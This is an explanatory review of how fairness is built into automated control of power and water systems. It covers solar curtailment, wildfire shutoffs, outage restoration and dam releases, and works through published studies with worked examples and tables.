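In *Fair Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for PV Active Control in LV Distribution Networks*, Vassallo, Benzerga and colleagues (2024) compared controllers trained with and without a fairness term. They simulated a low-voltage network with 20 customers, who all had solar panels. The controllers trained on about four months of data and then ran for the following eight.

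These controllers could also use reactive power, a back-and-forth flow of energy in alternating current that does no useful work but affects the voltage. An inverter can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, but this takes up some of its capacity. If the capacity is $S$ and the inverter handles an amount $Q$ of reactive power, the most solar power it can deliver is

$$P = \sqrt{S^2 - Q^2}$$

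Absorbing a small amount of reactive power reduces an inverter's maximum solar output very little. A 5 kVA inverter can absorb 1.4 kvar and still deliver 4.8 kW, but absorbing 3 kvar reduces its maximum to 4 kW.

Vassallo and colleagues trained three controllers. The first received penalties only for voltages that deviated from the normal level. The second also received penalties for large adjustments, which discouraged unnecessary cuts. The third had a further penalty for differences between each customer's cut and the average cut at that moment.

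| Penalties in training | Energy curtailed | Share of solar output | Highest voltage (normal = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage only | 20.7 MWh | 44% | 1.0321 |
| Voltage and size of adjustments | 2.65 MWh | 5.6% | 1.0497 |
| Voltage, size of adjustments and fairness | 8.77 MWh | 18% | 1.0409 |

All three controllers kept the voltage below the limit of 1.05. The voltage-only controller spread its cuts roughly evenly without any fairness term, but only because it cut so much from everyone.

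Adding the fairness term increased curtailment by 12 points, more than tripling it. Some of the increase was probably due to the imperfections of this particular controller rather than to fairness itself, because the highest voltage in eight months was well below the limit. A controller that shared cuts with as little total curtailment as possible would normally let the voltage rise close to the limit whenever it had to curtail anyone.

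The fairer controller was also unfair at times. When it curtailed anyone, the Gini coefficient ranged from 0.16 to 0.95. With 20 customers, 0.95 is the highest possible value and means that one customer bears the entire cut.

It is also unclear whether the worst-off customers gained. Average losses rose from about 133 kWh per customer to 439 kWh. Even if the fairer controller had spread its cuts evenly, only customers who had previously lost more than 439 kWh would have lost less. The paper reports inequality at each moment but not each customer's total loss, so it doesn't show whether any customers had lost that much.

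### Fairness at each moment or over time

There is a good case for judging fairness to solar customers over a longer period. A household paid for its exports cares mainly about its total earnings, so a large cut at noon matters less if the controller cuts its exports less later. Suppose two neighbors have panels facing in opposite directions. In the morning, one has 4 kW of surplus and the other has 1 kW, and the line requires a total cut of 3 kW. Equal cuts of 1.5 kW are impossible because the second home has only 1 kW to cut. If the positions reverse in the afternoon, each home can take the whole cut once, and both lose the same amount over the day.

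*Fair Dynamic Operating Envelopes using Distributed Multi-Period Optimal Power Flow* (2026) shows how this could work on a larger network. An operating envelope is a set of limits on how much power each customer may send or draw, and the network operator can change it during the day. In the simulation, the optimizer accounted for how much energy each customer had already lost. At hour 14, panels could produce about 6.1 MW, but the network had room for only about 3.6 MW. Two customers could export almost nothing at that hour, while others received generous limits. Over the whole day, however, no customer lost more than 11.31 percent of their available energy, a result that an optimizer with no record of earlier cuts could not reproduce.

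The choice of measure can still hide large losses. *Risk Assessment of Fair Multi-Period Dynamic Operating Envelopes under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a Jain index, an equality measure with a maximum of 1, of at least 0.98 under conditions that required curtailment. In some of those conditions, the Gini coefficient showed unequal cuts.

As with rides and refusals, such a contrast can arise when one measure covers the energy homes keep and the other covers the energy they lose. If nine homes each lose 1 percent of their output and the tenth home loses 25 percent, the Jain index of the shares they keep is 0.99, while the Gini coefficient of the shares they lose is 0.64. The Gini coefficient of the losses is more useful for finding a badly affected home at the end of the line.

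### Errors in the network data

Wei and colleagues say the learned controller's main advantage is that it does not depend on network data. But they trained it in a simulator, which needs a model of the line. Training on a real line would remove the need for a model, but the controller's early mistakes would affect the voltage in people's homes.

Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, tested how a controller performs when the model it trained on is wrong. They used the layout of a real German network with simulated future demand from electric cars and heat pumps. Only 10 percent of connection points had meters and equipment that the controller could use. They trained one version on accurate data and another on data with random errors in the properties of each line, typically around 5 percent, then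 tested both on the accurate model.

The version with accurate data reduced the total size of voltage and overload violations by 98.9 percent, compared with 79.6 percent for the version with faulty data. Violations remained in 60 cases with accurate data and 301 with faulty data, down from 726 without any control. Most of those violations were small, but in one group of cases the controller did nothing about relatively serious ones. The test cases involved low voltage and overloaded lines rather than high voltage from solar exports, so the figures may not apply directly to solar curtailment.

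Hoppe and colleagues report the total size of violations, the number of remaining cases and the total curtailment, but they do not break these down by location or measure who bore the errors. They ran both controllers on the same test cases, so they could compare curtailment and voltage at each connection point without another simulation. Even with perfect data, all curtailment would fall on the 10 percent of connection points that the controller could adjust.

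The three-home line shows why a breakdown would matter. Suppose the last segment raises the voltage twice as much as the records indicate. A controller using those records cuts each home's output by 0.5 kW and calculates a rise of $27r$, but the actual rise at the end is $31.5r$. The last home's inverter then has to cut another 1.125 kW to protect the line. That home loses 1.625 kW in total, more than three times as much as either of the others, although the controller assigned all three the same cut.

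A home can face a similar problem if each inverter has its own learned controller. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (2025) notes that a controller may have to correct the voltage more strongly when neighboring homes do nothing to regulate it.

### Equal energy and equal benefit

The fairness rules described so far compare amounts of power, but a kilowatt-hour is not worth the same to every household. *Economic Fairness of Operating Envelopes for Distributed Energy Resource Aggregations* (2026) distinguishes physical fairness in setting power limits from economic fairness, which considers the value of what those limits allow.

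The same issue arises in the virtual power plants that Chen and colleagues studied. In their model, households with more flexible equipment supply more energy at any given price and gain more from doing so. Households can therefore supply equal energy at equal prices for equal net benefit only if the price is so low that nobody sells anything.

In their Norwegian case study, each of the three rules raised households' total benefit. The study divided 1,233 households into three groups by flexibility, meaning how much electricity they could make available. The more flexible groups included more high-income households. Under the equal-energy and equal-price rules, the gains went mainly to the most flexible group. Only the equal-net-benefit rule shifted gains towards the least flexible group.

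Equal net benefit also reduced the combined benefit to households and the firm by 1.06 percent, while equal energy and equal prices increased it by 0.50 and 0.68 percent. A regulator looking only at combined benefit would reject the one rule that helped the least flexible households. These results concern income and equipment rather than location, but a network company that divides curtailment among homes must also choose what to equalize.

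Strict equality can waste energy here as well. In *Fairness as an Investment* (2026), a limit on differences between households in each period means that how much the most flexible households may supply depends on how much the least flexible can. If three households can supply 1, 4 and 5 kWh, perfect equality limits each to 1 kWh, for a total of 3 kWh instead of 10. *Fairness as an Investment* weighs this lost energy against the possibility that fairer treatment keeps households in the scheme.

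### Export limits in South Australia

South Australia already uses software to set solar export limits that vary by location. SA Power Networks, which runs the state's local power lines, traditionally let most homes export up to 5 kW per phase (most homes have one phase, or live supply wire), regardless of location. In a trial from September 2021 to June 2023, it offered limits that varied between 1.5 and 10 kW per phase, according to its *Flexible Exports for Solar PV Trial Final Report* (2023). The company's *Upcoming changes to small embedded generation connections* explains that compatible inverters regularly receive new limits over the internet, based on the available capacity at each location.

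Flexible limits make better use of the network by letting homes export more than 5 kW when there is room. But the benefits depend on location. SA Power Networks' *Your solar* says that some sites may never reach 10 kW and others may be unable to export at all. Its *Solar Flexible Exports* lists a guaranteed minimum of 1.5 kW in most areas but 0 kW on the single-wire lines that serve remote customers. SA Power Networks expects capacity to fall as more people install panels, gradually for most customers but sharply for a small group.

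Whether curtailment is fair to a customer at the end of a power line depends on what that customer is entitled to. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (Matt, Shilov and Bolognani, 2026) shows that existing curtailment rules are versions of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining rule. In its usual form, this rule gives everyone the same fraction of their largest possible gain over a fallback position. The curtailment rules differ in the reference points they use.

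Suppose the voltage limit on the three-home line is $12r$. If each home's reference point is the 5 kW its panels can export, the rule allows 2 kW each. If the reference point is instead what each home could export if it were alone on the line, the last home's is only 4 kW, because 4 kW crossing three segments already reaches the limit. The rule then allows 2.22 kW for each of the first two homes and 1.78 kW for the last. Total exports are slightly higher, but the last home gets less because its position on the line lowers its reference point.

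SA Power Networks acknowledges that its method of allocating capacity affects each customer's service. *SAPN response to AER consultation on Flexible Export Limits* argues that regulators should focus on outcomes that customers value instead of prescribing methods. That could work if the outcomes include service at the worst-served locations. The company reports in *Export services incentives* that it met agreed service levels 99.5 percent of the time in 2022, but a customer whose agreed minimum is zero could export nothing and the level would still count as met.

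The same presentation predicts that inverters are unlikely to curtail much solar because of high voltage in future, as flexible limits become normal. Even so, homes at the end of the line could remain at a disadvantage. A home with a limit of 1.5 kW can lose most of its potential exports without its inverter detecting a high voltage, so researchers would also have to count energy lost to the limits. The company's website lets customers check past export performance in their area, but an area average can hide differences between the first and last homes on a line.

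## Power shutoffs to prevent wildfires

Turning off a power line to prevent a wildfire, unlike curtailing solar power, leaves the homes that depend on the line without electricity. Strong winds can push branches into live wires and start a fire when it is hardest to contain. Power equipment causes less than 10 percent of reported wildfire ignitions in California but started nine of the state's twenty most destructive fires, according to *Optimal SVI-Weighted PSPS Decisions with Decision-Dependent Outage Uncertainty* (Greenough, Murakami and colleagues, 2025). Utilities therefore turn off lines preemptively in dangerous weather, a measure they call a public safety power shutoff.

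People make shutoff decisions with help from forecasts. *Sharing the Load* (Kody, West and Molzahn, 2022) explains that utilities typically turn off every line whose fire risk exceeds a set threshold, based on conditions such as wind, vegetation and the state of the line. *Optimal Load Shedding for Public Safety Power Shutoffs* (Rao, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2023) describes incident managers who rely on experience. Applying a threshold to each line separately ignores whether a town has another source of power. Researchers have designed optimization-based controllers that account for the whole network and have tested them in simulation.

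### Choosing which lines to turn off

The controller makes a yes-or-no choice for every line. Kody and colleagues write the problem for one day as

$$\min\ \frac{\alpha}{D}\sum_{t}\sum_{n} s_{n,t} \;+\; \frac{1-\alpha}{R}\sum_{\ell} r_\ell\, z_\ell$$

where $z_\ell$ is 1 if line $\ell$ stays on and 0 if it goes off, $r_\ell$ is the fire risk of leaving it on, and $s_{n,t}$ is the demand that node $n$ goes without in hour $t$. Engineers call this lost load, or load shed. Dividing by total demand $D$ and total risk $R$ puts both parts on the same scale, and α sets the importance of lost load relative to fire risk.

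The plan also has to obey the physics of the network:

$$0 \le s_{n,t} \le d_{n,t}, \qquad -\bar f_\ell\, z_\ell \le f_{\ell,t} \le \bar f_\ell\, z_\ell$$

The load cut at a node cannot exceed its demand $d_{n,t}$. The flow $f_{\ell,t}$ on a line must stay within its capacity $\bar f_\ell$ and must be zero if the line is off. At every node, generation plus incoming power must equal the demand served plus outgoing power. Further equations determine how power divides among the remaining routes, because operators cannot directly choose its route.

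### Why equity can be cheap

A network with 120 lines has more than $10^{36}$ combinations of lines to turn off. Many of these combinations result in about the same fire risk and lost load but black out different communities.

Suppose two towns are each served by one power line, and the two lines pose the same fire risk. To halve the total risk, the utility must turn off one line. The north town uses 10 MW and the south town uses 10.1 MW, so an optimizer that minimizes lost load turns off the north town's line. If conditions stay the same for ten days, it does so every day, and the north town loses 100 megawatt-days of electricity while the south town loses none. Alternating the shutoffs daily would raise the total loss by 0.5%, to 100.5 megawatt-days.

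The choice of town can even be arbitrary. Solvers often stop once they find a plan provably close to the best one, and Kody and colleagues accepted plans within 1 percent of it. Both plans for the two towns fall within that margin, so which town loses power could depend on the order in which the software searches.

Equity requires little sacrifice in this example because turning off either line is enough. If the north town's line posed 90 percent of the risk, turning off only the other line would not halve the total, so the north town would lose power every time, however much weight the objective gave to fairness.

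### Keeping a record of past outages

When a town depends on one line, shutting off that line cuts power to the whole town, so no single day's plan can treat the two towns equally. As with solar cuts, balancing the shutoffs over several days requires a record of earlier losses. Repeated shutoffs also add to the harm, because a family that has just replaced the food in its freezer may have to throw out the new food too.

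Kody and colleagues give each node a running tally of lost load:

$$S_{n,j} = \sum_{m=1}^{j-1} \eta^{\,j-1-m}\, L_{n,m}$$

Here $L_{n,m}$ is what node $n$ lost on day $m$, and $S_{n,j}$ is its tally at the start of day $j$. The forgetting factor η, set to 0.9, makes older outages count for less. If the north town loses power on the first day, its tally is 10 and the south town's is 0 at the start of the second, so a controller that gives enough weight to the tallies turns off the south town next. By the start of the third day, the north town's tally has fallen to 9 and the south town's is 10.1, so the same controller turns off the north town again.

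With η at 0.9, an outage keeps less than 5 percent of its original weight after a month of daily updates. A town's repeated outages in July would count for almost nothing by September. This rate of decay may suit a ten-day emergency, but a utility that wanted to share the burden over a whole fire season would need a factor closer to 1.

Each day, the controller first solves the problem without considering fairness. It then solves it again, minimizing a mix of lost load and unfairness while allowing at most 5 percent more fire risk than in the first plan. Kody and colleagues consider this extra risk acceptable because estimates of fire risk may be at least that uncertain. At the end of the day, the controller adds the actual losses to the tallies and repeats the process with new forecasts, a method called rolling optimization.

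### Results for ten days in June 2021

The test used an artificial network of 73 nodes and 120 lines, mapped onto southern California and parts of Arizona and Nevada. Kody and colleagues combined it with real California demand and daily fire forecasts for June 13 to 22, 2021, when fire risk stayed high. They tried three measures of unfairness. The first was the highest tally at any node. The second multiplied each node's new loss by its tally, so cutting off a recently affected town carried a larger penalty. The third was the range between the highest and lowest tallies.

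β is the weight on total lost load, and the remaining weight is on fairness. The table shows three of the plans.

| Plan | Demand not served | Fire risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 13.7% | 92.8% |
| Penalties based on past losses, β = 0.75 | 14.7% | 92.5% |
| Smallest range, β = 0.25 | 43.7% | 92.5% |

The penalties based on past losses spread outages much more evenly and increased lost load by only one percentage point. The remaining fire risk rose from 7.2 to 7.5 percent of the original, a relative increase of about 4 percent, within the 5 percent allowed. The fairer plans also turned off different lines, so the improvement did not come only from redistributing power over the same network.

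Minimizing the range more than tripled the lost load, probably because the controller narrowed the gap between towns by cutting power to less affected ones. Ogryczak described the same problem for clinics. Penalties based on past losses avoid it because an additional outage never lowers the penalty. With larger weights on fairness, results became erratic under the other measures too, possibly because the controller plans only one day ahead.

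The tallies count megawatts rather than the share of a town's demand, which puts small places at a disadvantage. Leaving aside the forgetting factor, a 10 MW town that is dark for ten days has the same tally as a 500 MW city that loses 5 percent of its power for four days. The controller would give both the same protection per megawatt, even though the town lost all its power. The artificial network also has many generators and alternative routes, so a real utility might find fewer plans that are almost equally good.

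### Vulnerability weights can increase outages

Utilities can also account for equity when they estimate fire risk. Greenough and colleagues multiply each line's expected fire damage by the social vulnerability of the census tracts it crosses, using an index of how well communities can cope with disasters. Suppose two lines each have a 1 percent chance of starting a fire that would burn 1,000 acres, and the vulnerability scores along their routes are 0.8 and 0.4. Each line's expected damage is 10 acres, so their weighted risks are 8 and 4. If the utility limits the total weighted risk to 5, it has to turn off the line through the more vulnerable area.

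This protects vulnerable residents from fire, but if the same line supplies them, they also lose power more often. Weighting lost load would instead help keep their power on. *Enhancing Operational Grid Resilience Against Wildfires Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainties* (Rao et al., 2026) includes such priority weights in its objective, but they represent the importance of loads such as hospitals, not the vulnerability of communities. In one of its simulated cases, sparing a more important load raised the total load cut from 54 to 75.6 MW.

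### Burying lines and the curse of aggregation

Rescheduling shutoffs does not help a town whose only line is also the most dangerous one, but the utility can bury that line. In *Equitably Allocating Wildfire Resilience Investments for Power Grids*, Pollack, Piansky and colleagues (2025) studied who would benefit if a planner spent up to $1 billion burying lines in Texas, enough for about 143 miles at their assumed cost of $7 million a mile. They used an optimizer to choose which lines to bury and which to turn off, based on an artificial version of the Texas grid and five days of fire forecasts from June 2021. Texas utilities had not historically used fire shutoffs, so the results describe a possible policy.

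Pollack and colleagues modeled their equity rules on Justice40, a Biden administration initiative to direct 40 percent of the benefits of certain federal investments to disadvantaged communities. They identified those communities with the government's Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool (CEJST) or its Social Vulnerability Index (SVI). The table shows the percentage of each group's demand that went unserved. All plans except the first spend $1 billion.

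| Plan | Everyone | Indigenous | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lines buried | 1.22 | 2.52 | 1.70 | 1.12 |
| Lowest total loss | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 40% of budget to CEJST communities | 0.35 | 1.07 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| 40% of improvement to CEJST communities | 0.45 | 1.41 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 40% of budget to SVI communities | 0.37 | 1.18 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 40% of improvement to SVI communities | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
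| Lowest loss for the worst-hit group | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

Minimizing total loss helped every group, but Indigenous residents' loss went from twice the average to almost three times the average. Hispanic residents, a much larger group, gained steadily as the budget grew. Three of the four index-based rules left Indigenous residents worse off than they were under the plan with no equity rule.

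The increase in total loss under these rules is expected, because adding a constraint can never lower the minimum. Requiring that a set share of the improvement go to vulnerable communities is particularly risky. If vulnerable communities gain 3 units and everyone else gains 7, the vulnerable communities' share is 30 percent. A planner can raise it to 40 percent by cutting everyone else's gain to 4.5, without doing anything more for vulnerable communities.

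#### How an average hides a group

Pollack and colleagues attribute much of the failure to what they call the curse of aggregation. An index gives one score to a whole census tract, so the score mostly reflects the majority. Suppose a tract has 2,000 residents, 80 of them Indigenous. If 40 percent of the Indigenous residents and 10 percent of the others are poor, the tract has 32 + 192 = 224 poor residents, a rate of 11.2 percent. The Indigenous residents' poverty rate is four times their neighbors', but it raises the tract's rate by only 1.2 points, so the tract would not be flagged by an index with a 20 percent threshold.

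The real tracts are similar. Indigenous people make up less than 1 percent of the Texas population, and under 5 percent even in the tracts where their share is highest. Many of those tracts are in the north and west, where fire risk is high and some lines would each cost more than $100 million to bury. The indices also measure general disadvantage rather than exposure to shutoffs. The SVI marked 38 percent of all Texas tracts as vulnerable, but only 28 percent of those that lost power in the simulation. Even a version of the CEJST based on wildfire risk within Texas missed the worst-hit areas.

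Combining groups of people has the same effect as combining places. If 80 Indigenous residents lose 10 percent of their electricity and 3,920 other minority residents lose 1 percent, minority residents as a whole lose 1.18 percent. A controller that compared only white and minority residents would not account for the larger loss among Indigenous residents.

#### Minimizing the worst group's loss

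The last plan in the table applies the max-min rule to racial and ethnic groups. It reduced the loss for Indigenous residents by 23 percent compared with the plan that minimized total loss, but raised the loss for the whole population by almost half. Because the Indigenous population is small, other residents lost roughly 70 or more times as much electricity as Indigenous residents gained. The optimizer can only choose which lines to shut off, so it also protects everyone who lives near Indigenous residents and leaves more people elsewhere without power.

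Some of the overall loss under the max-min rule was avoidable. When Pollack and colleagues combined the rule with the requirement that SVI communities receive 40 percent of the improvement, the Indigenous loss stayed at 0.75 percent, but the overall loss fell from 0.49 to 0.45 percent and no group did worse. The max-min objective treats plans as equal when the worst-hit group's loss is the same, so a planner could hold that loss at its minimum and then choose the lines again to minimize the total loss.

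Even a group's average loss can hide large differences within the group. A loss of 0.75 percent over five days could mean that everyone lost power for 54 minutes, or that 3 in every 400 people lost it for all five days. The model assigns each node's loss to groups in proportion to their numbers there, so it cannot be used to detect unequal treatment within a node. Explicitly using race in public investment decisions may also be illegal in some states, though Pollack and colleagues note that communities on federally recognized tribal lands often have special protections.

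### Who lost power in Texas in February 2021

Texas has already had a large deliberate blackout, caused by cold rather than fire. During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, power plants failed as demand for heating soared. The grid operator, ERCOT, told local utilities to disconnect customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing, and the utilities decided where. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some because of equipment failures rather than these deliberate shutoffs.

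Detailed records were not public, so researchers had to infer who was affected. *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm Uri* (Shah et al., 2023) used satellite images to find places that were unusually dark on the storm nights. In the fifth of areas with the largest minority share, 33 percent of people had no power, compared with 18 to 19 percent in predominantly white areas. The paper's statistical models estimated that minority areas were 1.5 to 3 times as likely to have an outage. An earlier analysis, announced by UMass Amherst, had estimated that they were four times as likely.

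The satellite estimates closely matched utility records in Austin, but in Houston they missed about a quarter of the places where sensors had detected outages. They also reflect only one moment each night, so they are better for identifying who was without power than for measuring how long outages lasted.

Lee, Maron and Mostafavi (2022), in *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm*, also covered duration, using phone activity in Harris County, which includes Houston. More than 90 percent of residents there lost power, so the length of the outage matters more than whether there was one. Lee and colleagues found longer and more extensive outages in low-income and minority areas. Phone activity is an imperfect substitute for outage records because it also drops when people leave home.

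The two studies disagree about income. Shah and colleagues found that outages were more likely in higher-income areas, particularly those with many minority residents. One reason may be that Shah and colleagues accounted for race and income together, while Lee and colleagues compared the poorest and richest quarters of tracts without separating income from race. The studies also cover different areas and measure different aspects of an outage.

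The cause is also disputed. E&E News' *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts* confirmed that parts of East Austin had a higher percentage of outages than neighboring downtown, which stayed brightly lit. Utilities said they were protecting places such as hospitals. In E&E News' *Texas grid crisis exposes environmental justice rifts*, Oncor, which serves Dallas, said it chose areas based on technical factors and denied that it had spared wealthy neighborhoods.

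Shah and colleagues tested whether protecting hospitals and other critical facilities explained the racial gap in outages. Areas with at least one such facility had 16 percent lower odds of an outage, too small a difference to explain the gap. The test may understate the effect, since protecting a hospital can also protect homes on the same circuit in neighboring areas. The gap could also come from where power plants and transmission lines failed, years of uneven investment, or the utilities' choices about whom to disconnect, but the satellite data cannot be used to separate these explanations.

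Findings from other outages are mixed. *Association of social vulnerability factors with power outage burden in Washington state* cites research on one utility that found longer outages in areas of greater American Indian disadvantage and attributed them to bureaucratic decisions rather than institutional bias. It also cites an analysis of eight Atlantic hurricanes that found a significant link between socioeconomic vulnerability and outage length for only two.

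### Deciding who gets power back first

In Tallahassee, Florida, officials choosing the order of power repairs after a storm relied heavily on the number of repair requests from each area. In *Uncertainty-aware Predict-Then-Optimize Framework for Equitable Post-Disaster Power Restoration*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined the city's records from Hurricane Michael in 2018. Outages lasted 34 percent longer in areas with ten or fewer requests than in other areas, and lower-income areas tended to wait longer. Officials had little information about who was without power, and residents of poorer areas were less likely to know how to report an outage.

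Jiang and colleagues trained a learned controller to send a repair team from one area to the next. Repair times are harder to predict in areas with few past requests. Reinforcement learning tends to favor choices with predictable results, so it would put those areas last. The system therefore estimates a range of repair times and calibrates it separately for low-, middle- and high-income areas. The controller is rewarded for shortening the average outage, and a fairness constraint limits the difference between income groups.

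In a simulation of 55 areas, the controller reduced the average outage from 57.5 hours under the city's actual repair order to 45.8 hours. It also reduced inequity, measured as the largest gap in outage duration between any two income groups, from 17.3 to 8.7, still above the limit of 8 that Jiang and colleagues had set. Both improved because the city's order was inefficient as well as unequal.

Optimization-based controllers can also distribute repairs more evenly. *Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems* (2026) simulated 30 days of outages and divided a network into repair zones by equity and workload instead of distance. This reduced unserved demand from about 12 percent to 2 percent.

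Mao, Mehrani and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Power Fairly*, simulated a 33-node network over 24 hours and found that only an earlier repair can help an area cut off from every source of power. Where areas are connected but power is short, the operator can make service more equal by dividing the supply differently, without changing the repair schedule.

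## Water releases from dams and shared village supplies

Dividing a scarce supply is also the central problem on a river in a drought, where upstream users can take water before it reaches anyone else. Suppose an upstream country needs 40 units of water and a downstream country needs 80, but only 60 are available. If the upstream country takes all it needs, the downstream country gets 20, a quarter of what it needs. Giving each country half of what it needs would also use 60 units. Yang and Block start from this trade-off between upstream and downstream availability to design a water-sharing policy for droughts.

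Researchers who design controllers for dams have handled equity in two ways. Some give each user a separate objective, compute many possible policies, and let people choose among them. Others optimize a measure of equity.

### Four dams on the Nile

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation of the Nile that includes the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam, the Roseires and Sennar dams downstream in Sudan, and the High Aswan Dam in Egypt. Ethiopia wants electricity from its dam, while Egypt fears that less water will reach its farms and turbines. Sudan could benefit from better flood control but worries about its own supply. Negotiations had stalled when the paper appeared.

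Once its reservoir is full, a hydropower dam mainly changes when water arrives downstream, because the turbines return the water to the river. Irrigation in Sudan, by contrast, uses up much of the water it takes, so less reaches Egypt.

Once a month for 20 simulated years, the controller takes the month and the storage at each dam as input and sets the percentage of water to release from each. It receives four separate rewards: for keeping the irrigation deficit small in Egypt, for keeping it small in Sudan, for keeping the Aswan water level high enough to generate power, and for generating electricity at the Ethiopian dam.

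With four objectives, usually no single policy is best on all of them. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The scores of the policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front. A simplified river with two objectives illustrates these definitions.

| Policy | Upstream power | Downstream irrigation | On the Pareto front? |
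|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | Yes |
| B | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| C | 2 | 9 | Yes |
| D | 5 | 5 | No, B is better on both |

Multi-objective RL tries to find the whole front, so that negotiators can see what each country would give up under each policy.

#### How well the algorithms found the front

Osika and colleagues compared algorithms by hypervolume, the size of the region of possible outcomes that a set of policies dominates, measured from a poor reference point. With two objectives, hypervolume is an area. If the reference point is zero on both objectives, policy A covers 9 × 2 = 18 units, B adds 24 and C adds 6, for a total of 48.

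The benchmark was evolutionary multi-objective direct policy search (EMODPS), an established water-planning method. It simulates many candidate release rules, keeps the best, and varies them to produce new candidates. The other three methods in the table are multi-objective RL algorithms.

| Method | Hypervolume (% of EMODPS) | Average number of policies found |
|---|---|---|
| EMODPS | 100 | 327 |
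| GPI-LS | 68 | 41 |
| PCN | 10 | 51 |
| CapQL | 1 | 9 |

GPI-LS searches using weighted sums of the objectives, which can miss some trade-offs, but it did far better than the other two RL methods. Osika and colleagues conclude that current multi-objective RL has trouble exploring a problem of this size.

The methods used different amounts of simulated experience. The RL algorithms trained for 200,000 monthly steps, while EMODPS had 20,000 evaluations. If each evaluation ran a policy for the full 20 years, as is usual for this method, EMODPS used 4.8 million simulated months, 24 times as many. Osika and colleagues set both limits based on when results stopped improving, so longer training might not have closed the gap.

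Hypervolume also gives little information about equity. In the two-objective example, policies A and C would cover 32 of the 48 units (67 percent) without the balanced policy B, while B alone would cover 75 percent. A score of 68 percent therefore doesn't show which compromises are missing, although GPI-LS did find a diverse range of policies on the Nile.

#### Unequal policies and Egypt's two objectives

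Policies A and C are on the front even though each leaves one side with a score of 2. A very unequal policy stays on the front as long as every alternative would make somebody worse off. Osika and colleagues report no measure of equity, so their results do not show how many of the 327 policies treat the three countries reasonably evenly, or whether any algorithm is better at finding such policies.

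Egypt also has two of the four objectives, which matters when people choose a policy from the front. The table gives hypothetical scores from 0 to 1 for two policies.

| Policy | Egypt, irrigation | Egypt, Aswan level | Sudan, irrigation | Ethiopia, power | Average of objectives | Average of countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

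Averaging the four objective scores makes the policies look equally good, but it gives Egypt half the weight because two of the objectives are Egyptian. Averaging by country makes the second policy look better. There is a case for keeping both Egyptian objectives because they can conflict. For example, releasing water to Egyptian farms lowers the level at Aswan.

People can apply a fairness standard to the Pareto front after the search. Znabei, in *Exploring Distributive Justice In Many-Objective Optimization*, a master's thesis on the same part of the Nile, tested a prioritarian standard, which gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. Some policies that looked good on the ordinary objectives were "highly unfavorable" by this standard. The test requires a common scale for different kinds of loss, such as Egypt's missing irrigation water and Ethiopia's missing electricity,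 and Znabei acknowledges that no such scale exists. A country can also score well overall while one of its districts is badly served.

### Putting equity into the search

*Distributive Justice in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Znabei, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2024) compared this kind of filtering with adding a principle of justice as an objective before the search. The two approaches produced significantly different trade-offs. A utilitarian objective, which counts total benefit, improved overall performance. An egalitarian objective produced a more diverse set of policies, and a prioritarian one made the trade-offs sharper. In the thesis, policies from the prioritarian search unexpectedly scored lower on average by the prioritarian standard.

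Adding an equality objective can bring onto the Pareto front policies that are more equal but help nobody, like Ogryczak's distant clinics. If one policy gives two countries scores of 9 and 5 and another gives them 5 and 5, the first dominates the second on the countries' scores alone, but the second joins the front once equality is also an objective. Adding a utilitarian or prioritarian total instead would not have this effect, because both totals rise when one country gains and the other loses nothing.

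#### Lake Como

Yang, Giuliani and Castelletti (2023) studied a regulated lake in northern Italy in *Operationalizing equity in multipurpose water systems*. The city of Como sits at the lowest point on the shore and floods when the lake is high. Farms downstream need water in summer, so storing more in spring helps them but raises Como's flood risk. Operators have traditionally considered only flooding and irrigation. Yang and colleagues also scored recreation, which suffers when the lake is low, and the river ecosystem, which needs flows close to natural ones.

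Their equity index is the standard deviation of the four scores divided by their mean, so lower is better. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 give an index of 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20. They ran EMODPS with four sets of objectives and counted the policies that scored above 0.85 for every use of the lake.

| Objectives in the search | Policies above 0.85 for all four uses | Share of policies found |
|---|---|---|
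| Flooding and irrigation | 0 | 0% |
| Flooding, irrigation and equity index | 47 | 15.8% |
| All four uses | 30 | 4.3% |
| All four uses and equity index | 49 | 6.1% |

The index made the biggest difference when the search otherwise ignored recreation and the ecosystem. Without it, no policy scored above 0.67 for recreation or 0.72 for the ecosystem.

The increase from 30 to 49 is harder to interpret. If a policy joins the front only because of the index, another policy must be at least as good for every use and better for at least one, and that policy would also pass the 0.85 test. With a perfect search, the index could therefore add only inferior compromises. Real searches are imperfect, so some of the extra policies may be good ones that the search without the index missed.

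The results also depend on how the scores are scaled. If flood scores can range from 0.7 to 1.0 and ecosystem scores from 0.6 to 0.9, a score of 0.85 on both is halfway up the flood range but five-sixths of the way up the ecosystem range. Rescaling the scores before calculating the index moved the most equitable policies towards better flood control and away from the ecosystem. Yang and colleagues therefore want stakeholders to help set the scales. The single authority that runs Lake Como could organize this, but the Nile dams belong to three governments.

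In *Exploring distributive justice in water resource allocation*, Rimon (2023) added an equality objective to six existing ones for the Conowingo Reservoir in the eastern United States, whose water is used for hydropower and cooling a nuclear plant, among other purposes. Measuring inequality by squared differences produced more equal outcomes than using the Gini coefficient, but the Gini coefficient gave higher overall performance.

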